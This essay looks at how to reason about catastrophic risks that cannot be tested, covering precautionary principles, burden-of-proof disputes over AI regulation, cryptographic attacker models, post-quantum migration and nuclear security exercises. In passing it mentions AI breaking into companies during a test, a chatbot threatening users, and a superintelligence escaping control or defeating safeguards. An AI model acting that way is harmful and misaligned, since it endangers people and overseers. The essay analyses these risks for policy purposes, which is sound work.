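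Critics of Pascal's wager answer that there might be another god who rewards only unbelievers. Manson made a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, that the remedy might also cause a catastrophe. Someone who would ban fossil fuels because they might make the planet uninhabitable has to consider that the ban might cause a depression that leads to nuclear war. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle, it both requires and forbids the ban. Similarly, a superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also be the only thing that could save everyone from an asteroid.

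This objection fails once there is better evidence for one possibility than for the other, because the two no longer cancel out. Pascal's argument also has philosophical defenders. Stephen Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, uses similar reasoning to argue that self-interest gives people a reason for precaution even if they doubt the models that predict catastrophe. His argument at least starts from models of global systems, which other people can examine and improve. Someone defending a claim about superintelligence needs something similar, such as an account of how training could produce dangerous goals.

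### Looking for the opposite possibility

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) proposed a way to sort the possibilities worth considering from the rest. He was writing about nanotechnology, which some people expected to cure diseases and others expected to replace the human race. He used the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion only from what an action *can* lead to.

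Some of these arguments are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down, because he loses nothing by doing so. Other arguments are much weaker, such as the argument that people should stop research on tiny devices for delivering drugs because the devices might turn out to be poisonous after years of use. The devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, so patients could lose a great deal if the research stopped.

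Hansson also pointed out that people can invent an unlimited number of such arguments, since almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war. He proposed two tests:

- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Brain implants might let somebody control another person's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people move again.
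- **Alternative causes.** Could the same harm come about just as plausibly without the action? Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology.

An opposite possibility of equal weight cancels the original argument but does not show that people should go ahead. The tests also apply to claimed benefits. When enthusiasts said that nanotechnology could make cheap fresh water from the sea, Hansson replied that nobody knew whether some other technology would do it first.

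For superintelligence, the test of alternative effects is hard to pass with ordinary benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. That would be an enormous good, but delaying it by a decade would be less bad than human extinction. To cancel the argument, a critic needs a possible benefit on the same scale, such as preventing extinction from another cause. The test of alternative causes is a more serious problem for a country that wants to stop alone, because another country might build superintelligence anyway. It is not an objection to an agreement that binds every country able to build it.

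### When the precaution could also be a disaster

The threshold changes quickly if the precaution has dangers of its own. Suppose the measure still costs 1 unit and halves the original risk, but adds a new chance *q* of an equally large disaster. It is then worth taking only if:

500p > 1 + 1,000q

Here *p* is the probability of the original disaster. The table shows how high *p* has to be before the measure pays.

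| Chance that the measure causes a disaster | Break-even chance of the original disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 10.2% |

Assuming a worse disaster does not help the defender here, because it increases the losses on both sides. With a loss of a billion units, the cost of the measure hardly matters, and the rule is that *p* must be more than twice *q*. People who say the stakes are too high to worry about cost may be right, but they still have to compare two probabilities that nobody can measure.

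Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that *q* is large. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (November 2026), a writer using the name wolajacy argues that AI progress depends heavily on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. The writer expects a pause to turn into a long decline and thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht objects more mildly that stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

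The AI researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of a permanent stop is small, because if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it for ever. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out in case there is never another way to get warm.

Much of this dispute is about whether a pause would be reversible. During a ten-year delay, people would die whom better medicine could have saved, but people could still build AI afterwards, so the delay would not be as great a disaster as extinction. A permanent stop might be, but wolajacy's permanent stop is also an irreversible harm that nobody has observed, and no number of years without AI could prove that it was permanent. Anyone who dismisses the extinction argument as untestable should dismiss this one too.

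### Is the precautionary principle incoherent?

The precautionary principle, which appears in many treaties and laws, is a general rule about harms that science has not established. It has no agreed wording. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. The Wingspread Statement, another standard version, goes further and holds that people *should* take precautions even if some causes and effects are not fully established. Both versions require more than a bare possibility of harm but less than proof.

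The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes versions that are rules for choosing an action from those about what people should believe or how they should reach decisions. Critics call the principle paralysing, unscientific or a source of irrational fear. The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more technical objection in a 2006 paper, arguing that no version that is a rule for choosing an action is consistent with three other conditions of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out and disputes this argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

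Peterson divided outcomes into "fatal" ones, which are bad enough to call for precaution, and all the rest. He then proposed a weak condition that he thought every supporter of the principle should accept. If two acts could each lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should choose the other. Outcomes that are negligibly unlikely do not count. The three other conditions are roughly these:

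- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, nobody should prefer the other.
- **Total order.** People can rank all the acts consistently. For instance, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- **Trade-offs.** If a mediocre outcome becomes more likely relative to a good one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.

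A simplified example shows the conflict. A farmer can lower the dose of a pesticide, which will make a poor harvest a little more likely and deaths a little less likely. By the trade-off condition, some lower dose should be exactly as good as the full one. But if that dose is sufficiently less likely to kill people, the precautionary condition makes it better than the full one, which contradicts their being equally good.

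Boyer-Kassem rejects three parts of the argument. First, Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes of each act, but many supporters of the principle want it most when they cannot. For example, nobody had listed ozone damage as a possible effect of the chemicals in refrigerators. Second, the trade-off condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a risk of catastrophe, which many supporters deny. Third, Peterson's precautionary condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

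Philosophers remain divided over Peterson's argument. *General Cautions about Precaution* (Stewart, 2021) cites one who found it convincing and another, Boyer-Kassem, who did not. Peterson did not oppose precaution in general. He, Sandin and colleagues had earlier written *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, which defended the principle against the complaints that it is vague, too absolute and dismissive of science.

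Rejecting trade-offs also means that people could not accept even the tiniest increase in the risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefit. Supporters can avoid this by ignoring very small increases, or by ignoring increases that leave the total risk very small. Orri Stefánsson, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that each of these exceptions conflicts with some other condition that he thinks a good rule should meet. For example, a rule that ignored any increase below one in a million would allow a thousand slightly smaller ones in succession, which together could add almost one in a thousand to the risk.

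Peterson's result does not affect the argument with the 0.2% threshold, because expected losses let people trade a risk of disaster against ordinary losses. But that argument needs probabilities, so people who think no sensible probability is available need another rule, and they are the ones who have to answer Peterson and Stefánsson.

### Conditions on the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a rule of this kind, but only for special circumstances. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, face unacceptable outcomes under the other options, and are considering only realistic outcomes.

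Superintelligence clearly meets the third condition if it could kill everyone, and arguably meets the first. The second is doubtful, because people with incurable diseases care a great deal about what AI might do for them. The whole dispute is about the fourth. Gardiner's principle allows people to act without knowing a probability, but they still need a reason to think the worst outcome is realistic.

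Daniel Steel, another philosopher who defends precaution, asked for "a scientifically plausible mechanism" by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. He also required precautions to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to choose the less costly of the consistent precautions.

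Steel answers Manson's catastrophe principle by appealing to consistency. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify banning fossil fuels, then a bare possibility that the ban would lead to nuclear war is enough to forbid the ban. If a plausible mechanism is required instead, people can ban the fuels without contradiction as long as nobody can describe an equally plausible path from the ban to a war. By the same standard, people who want to stop AI because of a detailed argument about its goals have to consider equally detailed arguments about what would happen if they stopped it, but they can ignore a vague fear that something might go wrong.

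In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), a paper mainly about climate change, Gregor Betz examined what it takes to call a worst case possible. If scientists report only outcomes that they have shown to be consistent with what they know, they may leave out the real worst case, but if they report everything they have not ruled out, they may include wild speculation. Betz proposed that they tell policymakers which possibilities they have established and which they have merely failed to refute.

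This distinction is useful for AI. An AI breaking into real companies during a test is an established possibility, because it has happened. Nobody has established or refuted the possibility that a superintelligence could escape from any computer. The ignition of the atmosphere was in the same position until physicists' calculations ruled it out. A government might pay for cheap precautions against an unrefuted possibility and save expensive ones for possibilities with more support. But Betz's labels do not determine how much it should spend, and the usual rules of decision-making do not distinguish between two grades of possibility.

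### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when neither side can prove its case. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Medicine regulators place it on the manufacturer, which must provide evidence that a new drug is safe enough before selling it. Drug companies can do this with clinical trials, but nobody can yet run a comparable trial of a superintelligence. Without such a trial, neither developers nor critics can prove whether a superintelligence would be safe, so putting the burden on developers would stop them from legally building one, and putting it on critics would let developers go ahead.

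Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" usually place the burden of proof on those who want new rules. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

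Casper and colleagues warn that a high standard of evidence can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study the harms that are easiest to measure, and AI companies pay for much of the research. A government that waits for evidence may depend on the companies it would regulate to provide it.

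They add that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", language much like that of the recent AI debate. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that the critics of AI regulation are wrong. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying it. There is no comparable evidence that a superintelligence would defeat its safeguards.

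Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, and *process* rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by independent experts, reports of serious incidents, and protection for employees who reveal violations.

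This removes much of the apparent disagreement with Bommasani's group, whose high standard was for policies that commit governments heavily. A register is cheap, easy to abolish and useful even if AI turns out to be safe, so it can be worth having even when disaster is very unlikely. One worry is that such rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information gathered persuaded policymakers, which is a little too optimistic, since officials can misread information or use it as a pretext. But the argument for process rules cannot justify a ban on building superintelligence, because a ban is a substantive rule.

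*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, takes a harder line. Its writer accepts cheap preparation for AI threats as part of a country's general emergency planning, but calls existential risk from AI an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. One commenter answered that keeping things as they are is also a decision, and that nobody has shown it to be right. The writer replied that the real alternative to acting on AI is spending the money on something with proven benefits. This argument is strong for charities, which have limited funds, but weaker for governments, which can pass a law on AI without giving up their malaria programmes.

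### Treating uncertainty as safety

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a danger is small because nobody can predict it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of making this mistake. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that people should "take the plunge".

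Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The situation is completely uncertain, but nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Even if killing everyone were only one of a hundred things the aliens might want, the danger would not necessarily be 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

Past cases do not settle the matter either. An optimist can say that none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, so the danger from a new one is close to zero. A pessimist can answer that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which would put the danger close to 100%. Each has chosen the comparison that suits them, and each must explain why AI is more like one group than the other before using the resulting estimate.

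Alexander goes too far when he adds that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone with no idea what the aliens want would then give 50% each to their being murderers, missionaries and traders. These probabilities add up to 150%, which is impossible if the aliens can be only one of the three. Dividing the possibilities into true and false is no safer than dividing them into a hundred. Alexander's own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 33% at the time, and it therefore has to rest on arguments about AI, not on uncertainty alone.

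Cowen also argued that it is easier to describe how the world might end than how it might carry on despite its problems, so people who spend years imagining the future may become more pessimistic than their evidence justifies. Alexander did not answer this. Hansson's search for opposite possibilities is a partial remedy. People who have written a detailed story about disaster should put as much work into a story in which things go well, and into one in which the precaution fails.

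### How one proposal assigns the burden

In November 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law on the most advanced AI. He opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks companies must slow down. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" by building AI carefully.

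His proposals assign the burden of proof differently. The table is based partly on passages that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Measure | Who has to show what | What happens if nobody can show anything |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and incident reports | Developers describe the risks and disclose serious incidents | Development continues |
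| Outside testing, and evaluators inside companies | Testers and evaluators look for dangers and faulty safeguards | Development continues |
| Government power to block a model | Officials find that the risk to the public is unacceptable | Development continues |
| Blocking models above a capability threshold unless safety has improved | Developers, presumably, show that safety has improved | Development stops |
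| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors | Nobody has to prove danger or safety | The model waits |

The waiting period would avoid much of the argument about testability, because officials would have to decide only whether a new model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, not whether it was secretly hostile. Existing tests can measure capability to some extent. A precaution can therefore have a testable trigger even when the danger itself can't be tested, although the length of the wait still depends on a judgement about how large the danger is.

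Lifland supports the wait but thinks it is much too short. His group's model predicts that the wait would delay AI able to do all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. These forecasts are uncertain, but the disagreement is about how long it would take to make the risk small. A few months are valuable if careful engineering can do that within a year or two, but achieve little if nobody will know how to make a superintelligence safe for a decade.

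Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risk small. The complaint is fair, since Amodei's claim is as untested as the pessimists'. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and that liability alone is not enough. Courts cannot award damages after an accident that leaves nobody alive to sue.

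Alek Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, argues against making developers carry the whole burden of proof in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Under the system he criticises, a company must halt development until it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so the system would stop such models if it were applied strictly. Westover instead expects auditors under commercial and political pressure to approve weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before with official approval. The system could also hold companies back for too long, which might let an adversary get ahead.

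Westover would instead restrict companies' use of AI in AI research now, for example by barring them from using any model less than six months old. One reason is that restrictions may take longer to work than expected, so it is unwise to wait until disaster is close. Westover also argues that recent security failures are enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Those failures have been observed, so this argument does not depend on any claim about what a superintelligence would do. However, they are stronger evidence that companies are careless than that humanity is in danger, so they support a modest slowdown better than a ban.

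Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Some of the resistance concerned who should judge the evidence. After the September essay, Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The November outline partly addresses this by giving powers to government and outside testers. But until a legislature adopts something like it, much depends on Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, which leaves Anthropic to decide how much evidence of danger is enough.

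## Worst-case assumptions in security engineering

Engineers who protect secrets usually assume an enemy more capable than any they have met. Locksmiths can learn from burglaries which locks fail, but a spy who reads another country's coded messages leaves no trace and has every reason to keep quiet. Known attacks are therefore a poor guide to what the best attackers can do. Codes also stay in use for decades, and attackers keep learning during that time.

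### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that unlocks the messages. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A former official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the researcher Steven Bellovin that people there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

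Kerckhoffs's rule is about what to rely on, and it is not a prediction that the enemy will learn the design. Armies sometimes keep designs secret for years. But if an army's security depends on a secret design, one bribed clerk can force it to replace every machine, whereas an army that loses a key can choose another. Assuming that the enemy knows the design also does little harm if the assumption is wrong, since a cipher that is safe when the enemy knows the design is at least as safe when the enemy doesn't.

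The rule stops short of assuming that the enemy has the key. That assumption would make design pointless, because no cipher could keep a message secret from an enemy who also had the key.

### What an attacker model contains

An attacker model is a written statement of what a designer assumes an attacker knows, wants and can do. An encryption method published by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal in 1985 provides a short example.

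Everyone knows a huge prime number *p* and another number *g*, both carefully chosen. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by *p*. Bob picks a secret number *a* and publishes A = gᵃ. To send him a message *m*, which is also a number, Alice picks a random number *b* and sends two results:

B = gᵇ and C = m × Aᵇ

Bob raises B to the power *a*. This gives gᵃᵇ, the same number as Aᵇ, so he can divide C by it and recover *m*.

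A standard attacker model for this method has four parts:

- **What the attacker sees:** the design, *p*, *g*, Bob's public number A, and everything Alice sends.
- **What it may ask for:** the encryption of any message it likes, since anyone can use Bob's public number. It may not ask Bob to decrypt anything.
- **How much it can compute:** at most 2¹²⁸ steps, for example. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years for that.
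- **What counts as a win:** the attacker names two messages, someone tosses a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker says which. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the attacker wins if it does noticeably better, such as 60%.

The last part deliberately sets a low bar for the attacker. The method has failed if the attacker can tell "attack" from "retreat" slightly better than chance, even if it can't recover a single word of an unknown message.

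Small changes to the model can change whether a method counts as secure. Suppose the attacker can get Bob to decrypt other messages, perhaps because his computer automatically answers whatever it receives. The attacker multiplies C by 4, sends Bob the result as if it were a new message, gets back 4*m*, and divides by 4. Elgamal's method is useless against this attacker, but cryptographers have since designed methods that withstand the attack.

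An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every value of *a* until gᵃ matched A. Shannon proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, keeps messages secret even from such an attacker. But its users must share a random key as long as everything they will ever send, and never reuse any of it, so it is rarely practical.

### From a successful attack to a solved problem

Nobody has proved outright that Elgamal's method is secure. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who can break it, within the model, can also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. The problem is this: given gᵃ, gᵇ and a third number Z, decide whether Z is gᵃᵇ or a random number. The proof turns an attacker into a solver:

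1. Suppose some attacker picks the right message 60% of the time.
2. Take a case of the hard problem, and give the attacker gᵃ as if it were Bob's public number.
3. Let the attacker name two messages. Toss a coin to choose one of them, *m*, and hand over gᵇ and m × Z as if Alice had sent them.
4. If Z is gᵃᵇ, this is a real encryption, so the attacker is right 60% of the time.
5. If Z is random, m × Z is random too and carries no information about *m*. The attacker can only guess, and is right 50% of the time.
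6. So answer "Z is gᵃᵇ" when the attacker is right, and "Z is random" when it is wrong.

If the two kinds of case are equally common, this answer is correct 55% of the time. Repeating the steps with disguised versions of the same case makes a correct answer almost certain. An efficient attacker could therefore be used to solve the problem efficiently, so if the problem has no efficient solution, there is no efficient attacker.

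The proof does not depend on how the attacker works, so it covers even methods that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers can therefore reason about an attacker they have never observed, without having to guess what it will do.

If the proof's steps contain no mistake, an observation can overturn only its assumptions. One assumption is that the problem is hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small things to calculate, could solve it efficiently. The six steps are still valid, but they give no protection against an attacker with such a computer.

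The other premise is that the model matches the world. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its makers wrote about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, and proved among other things that programs could not read each other's secrets. Four years later, researchers disclosed an attack called Spectre. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early, which changes how long later steps take. An attacker could work out the secrets by timing those steps. The proof left out timing, so Spectre broke the real system without contradicting the proof.

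### Preparing for a machine that does not exist

Shor's method also threatens RSA, an encryption system used across the internet. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger one. In the common version, RSA-2048, the larger number has 617 decimal digits. No existing quantum computer can factor it, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) notes. Governments and companies are replacing RSA and related systems anyway, a process called the migration to post-quantum cryptography. In 2024 the White House estimated that the migration would cost US federal agencies about $7.1 billion over a decade, excluding national security systems.

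The main reason for haste is that an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the machine arrives. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality:

x + y > z

Here *x* is how many years a secret must last, *y* is how many years the migration will take, and *z* is how many years remain until someone has the machine. If the inequality holds, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose hospital records must stay private for 15 years and the migration takes 10. The last records sent under the old system must stay private until 25 years from now, so a machine that arrives in 20 years would expose some of them. EconoTimes reports an official estimate that adopting the new methods everywhere could take 10 to 20 years.

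Nobody can take back a recording, so this harm is irreversible. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a file, are a less urgent concern because a forger needs a working machine at the time of the forgery.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other two are for digital signatures. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it. Signature standards have spread more slowly.

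President Trump signed a long-awaited order in June 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). It requires federal agencies to protect key agreement in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and signatures by the end of 2031. Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

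*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a slower schedule for everyone else who follows NIST's standards. NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Even this schedule may be too fast for some. In October 2026, government auditors found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices they checked.

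### How big a machine it would take

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so easily disturbed that engineers expect to need hundreds of physical qubits for each reliable one. The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026).

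Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the task would take 20 million qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the estimate to under one million with the same assumptions about the hardware. The whole reduction came from better algorithms and better error correction. Someone who had planned to start worrying when a laboratory got close to 20 million qubits would, by the later estimate, have set the threshold more than twenty times too high.

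Gidney shows his arithmetic in enough detail for others to check it. The quantum computation needs 1,280 reliable qubits in dense storage at 430 physical qubits each, 131 in faster storage at 1,352 each, and another 170,352 physical qubits for computing. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million in case something goes slightly worse than planned. The figures of 430 and 1,352 are projections of how well error correction will work, because nobody has a machine that could be used to measure them.

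Gidney saw no way to cut the total by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) put it below 100,000, using error-correcting codes that pack reliable qubits more tightly but usually need links between distant qubits. In October, Londe's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) reached about 23,000 with a type of qubit that should almost never suffer one of the two main kinds of error.

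| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | One error per 1,000 operations, with links only between neighbouring qubits |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | About a month | The same error rate, with more compact codes |
| Londe | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits with none of one kind of error |

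The last two rows are not directly comparable with the first two, because part of the reduction comes from assuming different hardware. Working out which errors have occurred is slow with the compact codes, which could make the running time much longer. Londe's figure rises to about 45,000 if the rarer error occurs in each qubit once an hour instead of about once a century.

### What people have measured and what they assume

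The case for migrating combines premises of very different quality.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048. | Shor's mathematics, plus quantum mechanics, which physicists have tested extensively |
| It would need about 6.5 billion of the costliest type of operation. | A calculation that other people can check |
| Errors will stay near one in 1,000 in a machine with a million qubits. | Measurements on small devices, extended by assumption to large ones |
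| Someone will build the machine soon enough to matter. | Forecasts that disagree widely |
| Adversaries are storing traffic to read later. | An obvious motive and ample storage, but little public evidence of how much they keep |
| The new standards will resist quantum computers. | Years of failed attempts to break them |

The third premise can be partly tested. In 2024 Google's researchers reported that errors on a 105-qubit chip became rarer as they spread each reliable qubit over more physical ones. That supports the principle, although a machine ten thousand times larger could fail in ways a small chip does not.

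The fourth is the weakest. Coker reports warnings from companies such as Microsoft that a code-breaking machine could appear within five years, while EconoTimes mentions cryptographer Adam Back's estimate of 20 to 40 years.

In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog* (2025), the best-known sceptics, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus, attacked the evidence of progress. They argued that experimenters had set their factoring records with numbers chosen to be easy, or had used the known answer to simplify the calculation. The dog matched two of the records by barking three times, since 3 is a factor of both 15 and 21. Larger records often used products of two almost equal primes, which are trivial to factor and which makers of real RSA keys avoid. For instance, 10,403 is one less than 102², so it must be 101 × 103.

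This is a good reason to ignore the records, but a weaker reason to stop the migration, because the estimates of Gidney and others do not depend on those records. Defenders of the migration expect quantum computers to factor nothing impressive until error correction works on a large scale, and then to improve quickly. That argument could excuse any lack of progress, so its defenders also need to predict what will happen first. Londe proposes a smaller code-breaking problem as a milestone, which should take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Engineers can also check whether errors keep falling as their machines grow.

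Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports discouraging the old methods after that date: "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." His argument holds even if the sceptics are probably right about the date, provided the new methods are at least as safe as the old ones.

### An attack on the new standards

In November 2026 that condition came into doubt. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for the type of problem that ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA rely on for their security. Both standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their designers chose lattices with extra algebraic structure to make the calculations faster, and the new algorithm exploits that structure.

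Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gave its verdict on the day of publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the computation the attack requires grows roughly as n^(c × log n), where *n* measures the size of each structured block and *c* is a constant. Cryptographers had expected it to grow much faster with *n*.

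The constant *c* makes an enormous difference. The standards fix *n* at 256, which is 2⁸, so with logarithms to base 2 the formula gives 2 to the power 64*c* steps. If *c* were 1, that would be 2⁶⁴ steps, which large organisations can run on ordinary computers. If *c* were 16, it would be 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack is therefore much slower than older methods, which are already far too slow to be practical. But CIRG expects people to improve it soon, and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards in use.

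Ryan then told people who already use the new standards to do nothing for now, since they are more likely to lose secrets by rushing to replace them than through this attack. Two days later NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration from the old methods, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. This doesn't conflict with Ryan's advice, which was for people who had already migrated. NIST remained confident in its standards, but also wanted cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is making analysis much more powerful.

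CIRG recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break them all. It also wanted engineers to be able to swap methods quickly. NIST had already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the extra structure. Its other papers strengthened the case for those unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

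### Guards and mock attackers

Owners of nuclear power plants also prepare for attackers they have not encountered. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives them a written description, called the design basis threat, of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The public version describes a well-trained and dedicated group, willing to kill and die, that may have automatic weapons, explosives, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The exact number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret.

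The threat description has an upper limit. Plants do not have to defend against attacks by enemy states, which another rule leaves to the government. When the NRC revised the description after the September 2001 attacks, it also left out the deliberate crash of a large airliner and dealt with that separately.

Limits like these make the job possible. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had chosen them. It found that the process gave the appearance of basing changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than on the terrorist threat itself. If the changes were made that way, the NRC's description of the threat would reflect what owners were willing to pay for as much as what attackers could do.

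The NRC checks the defences with mock attacks. A team with laser weapons tries to reach enough vital equipment to cause a release of radioactive material, while the plant's guards try to stop it. A 2005 law required such an exercise at each plant at least once every three years.

When mock attackers succeed, they show a particular way in, which the owner can then close. In the 1990s, they exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested, even though the owners knew the dates months in advance.

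A win for the guards is weaker evidence. A defence that would fail against one attack in five still has a 51% chance of beating three mock attacks in a row. Guards who know roughly when to expect an attack may be more alert than usual, and the mock attackers don't use real explosives. The choice of attackers matters too. In 2004 the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for plants across the country, although it already guarded nearly half of them.

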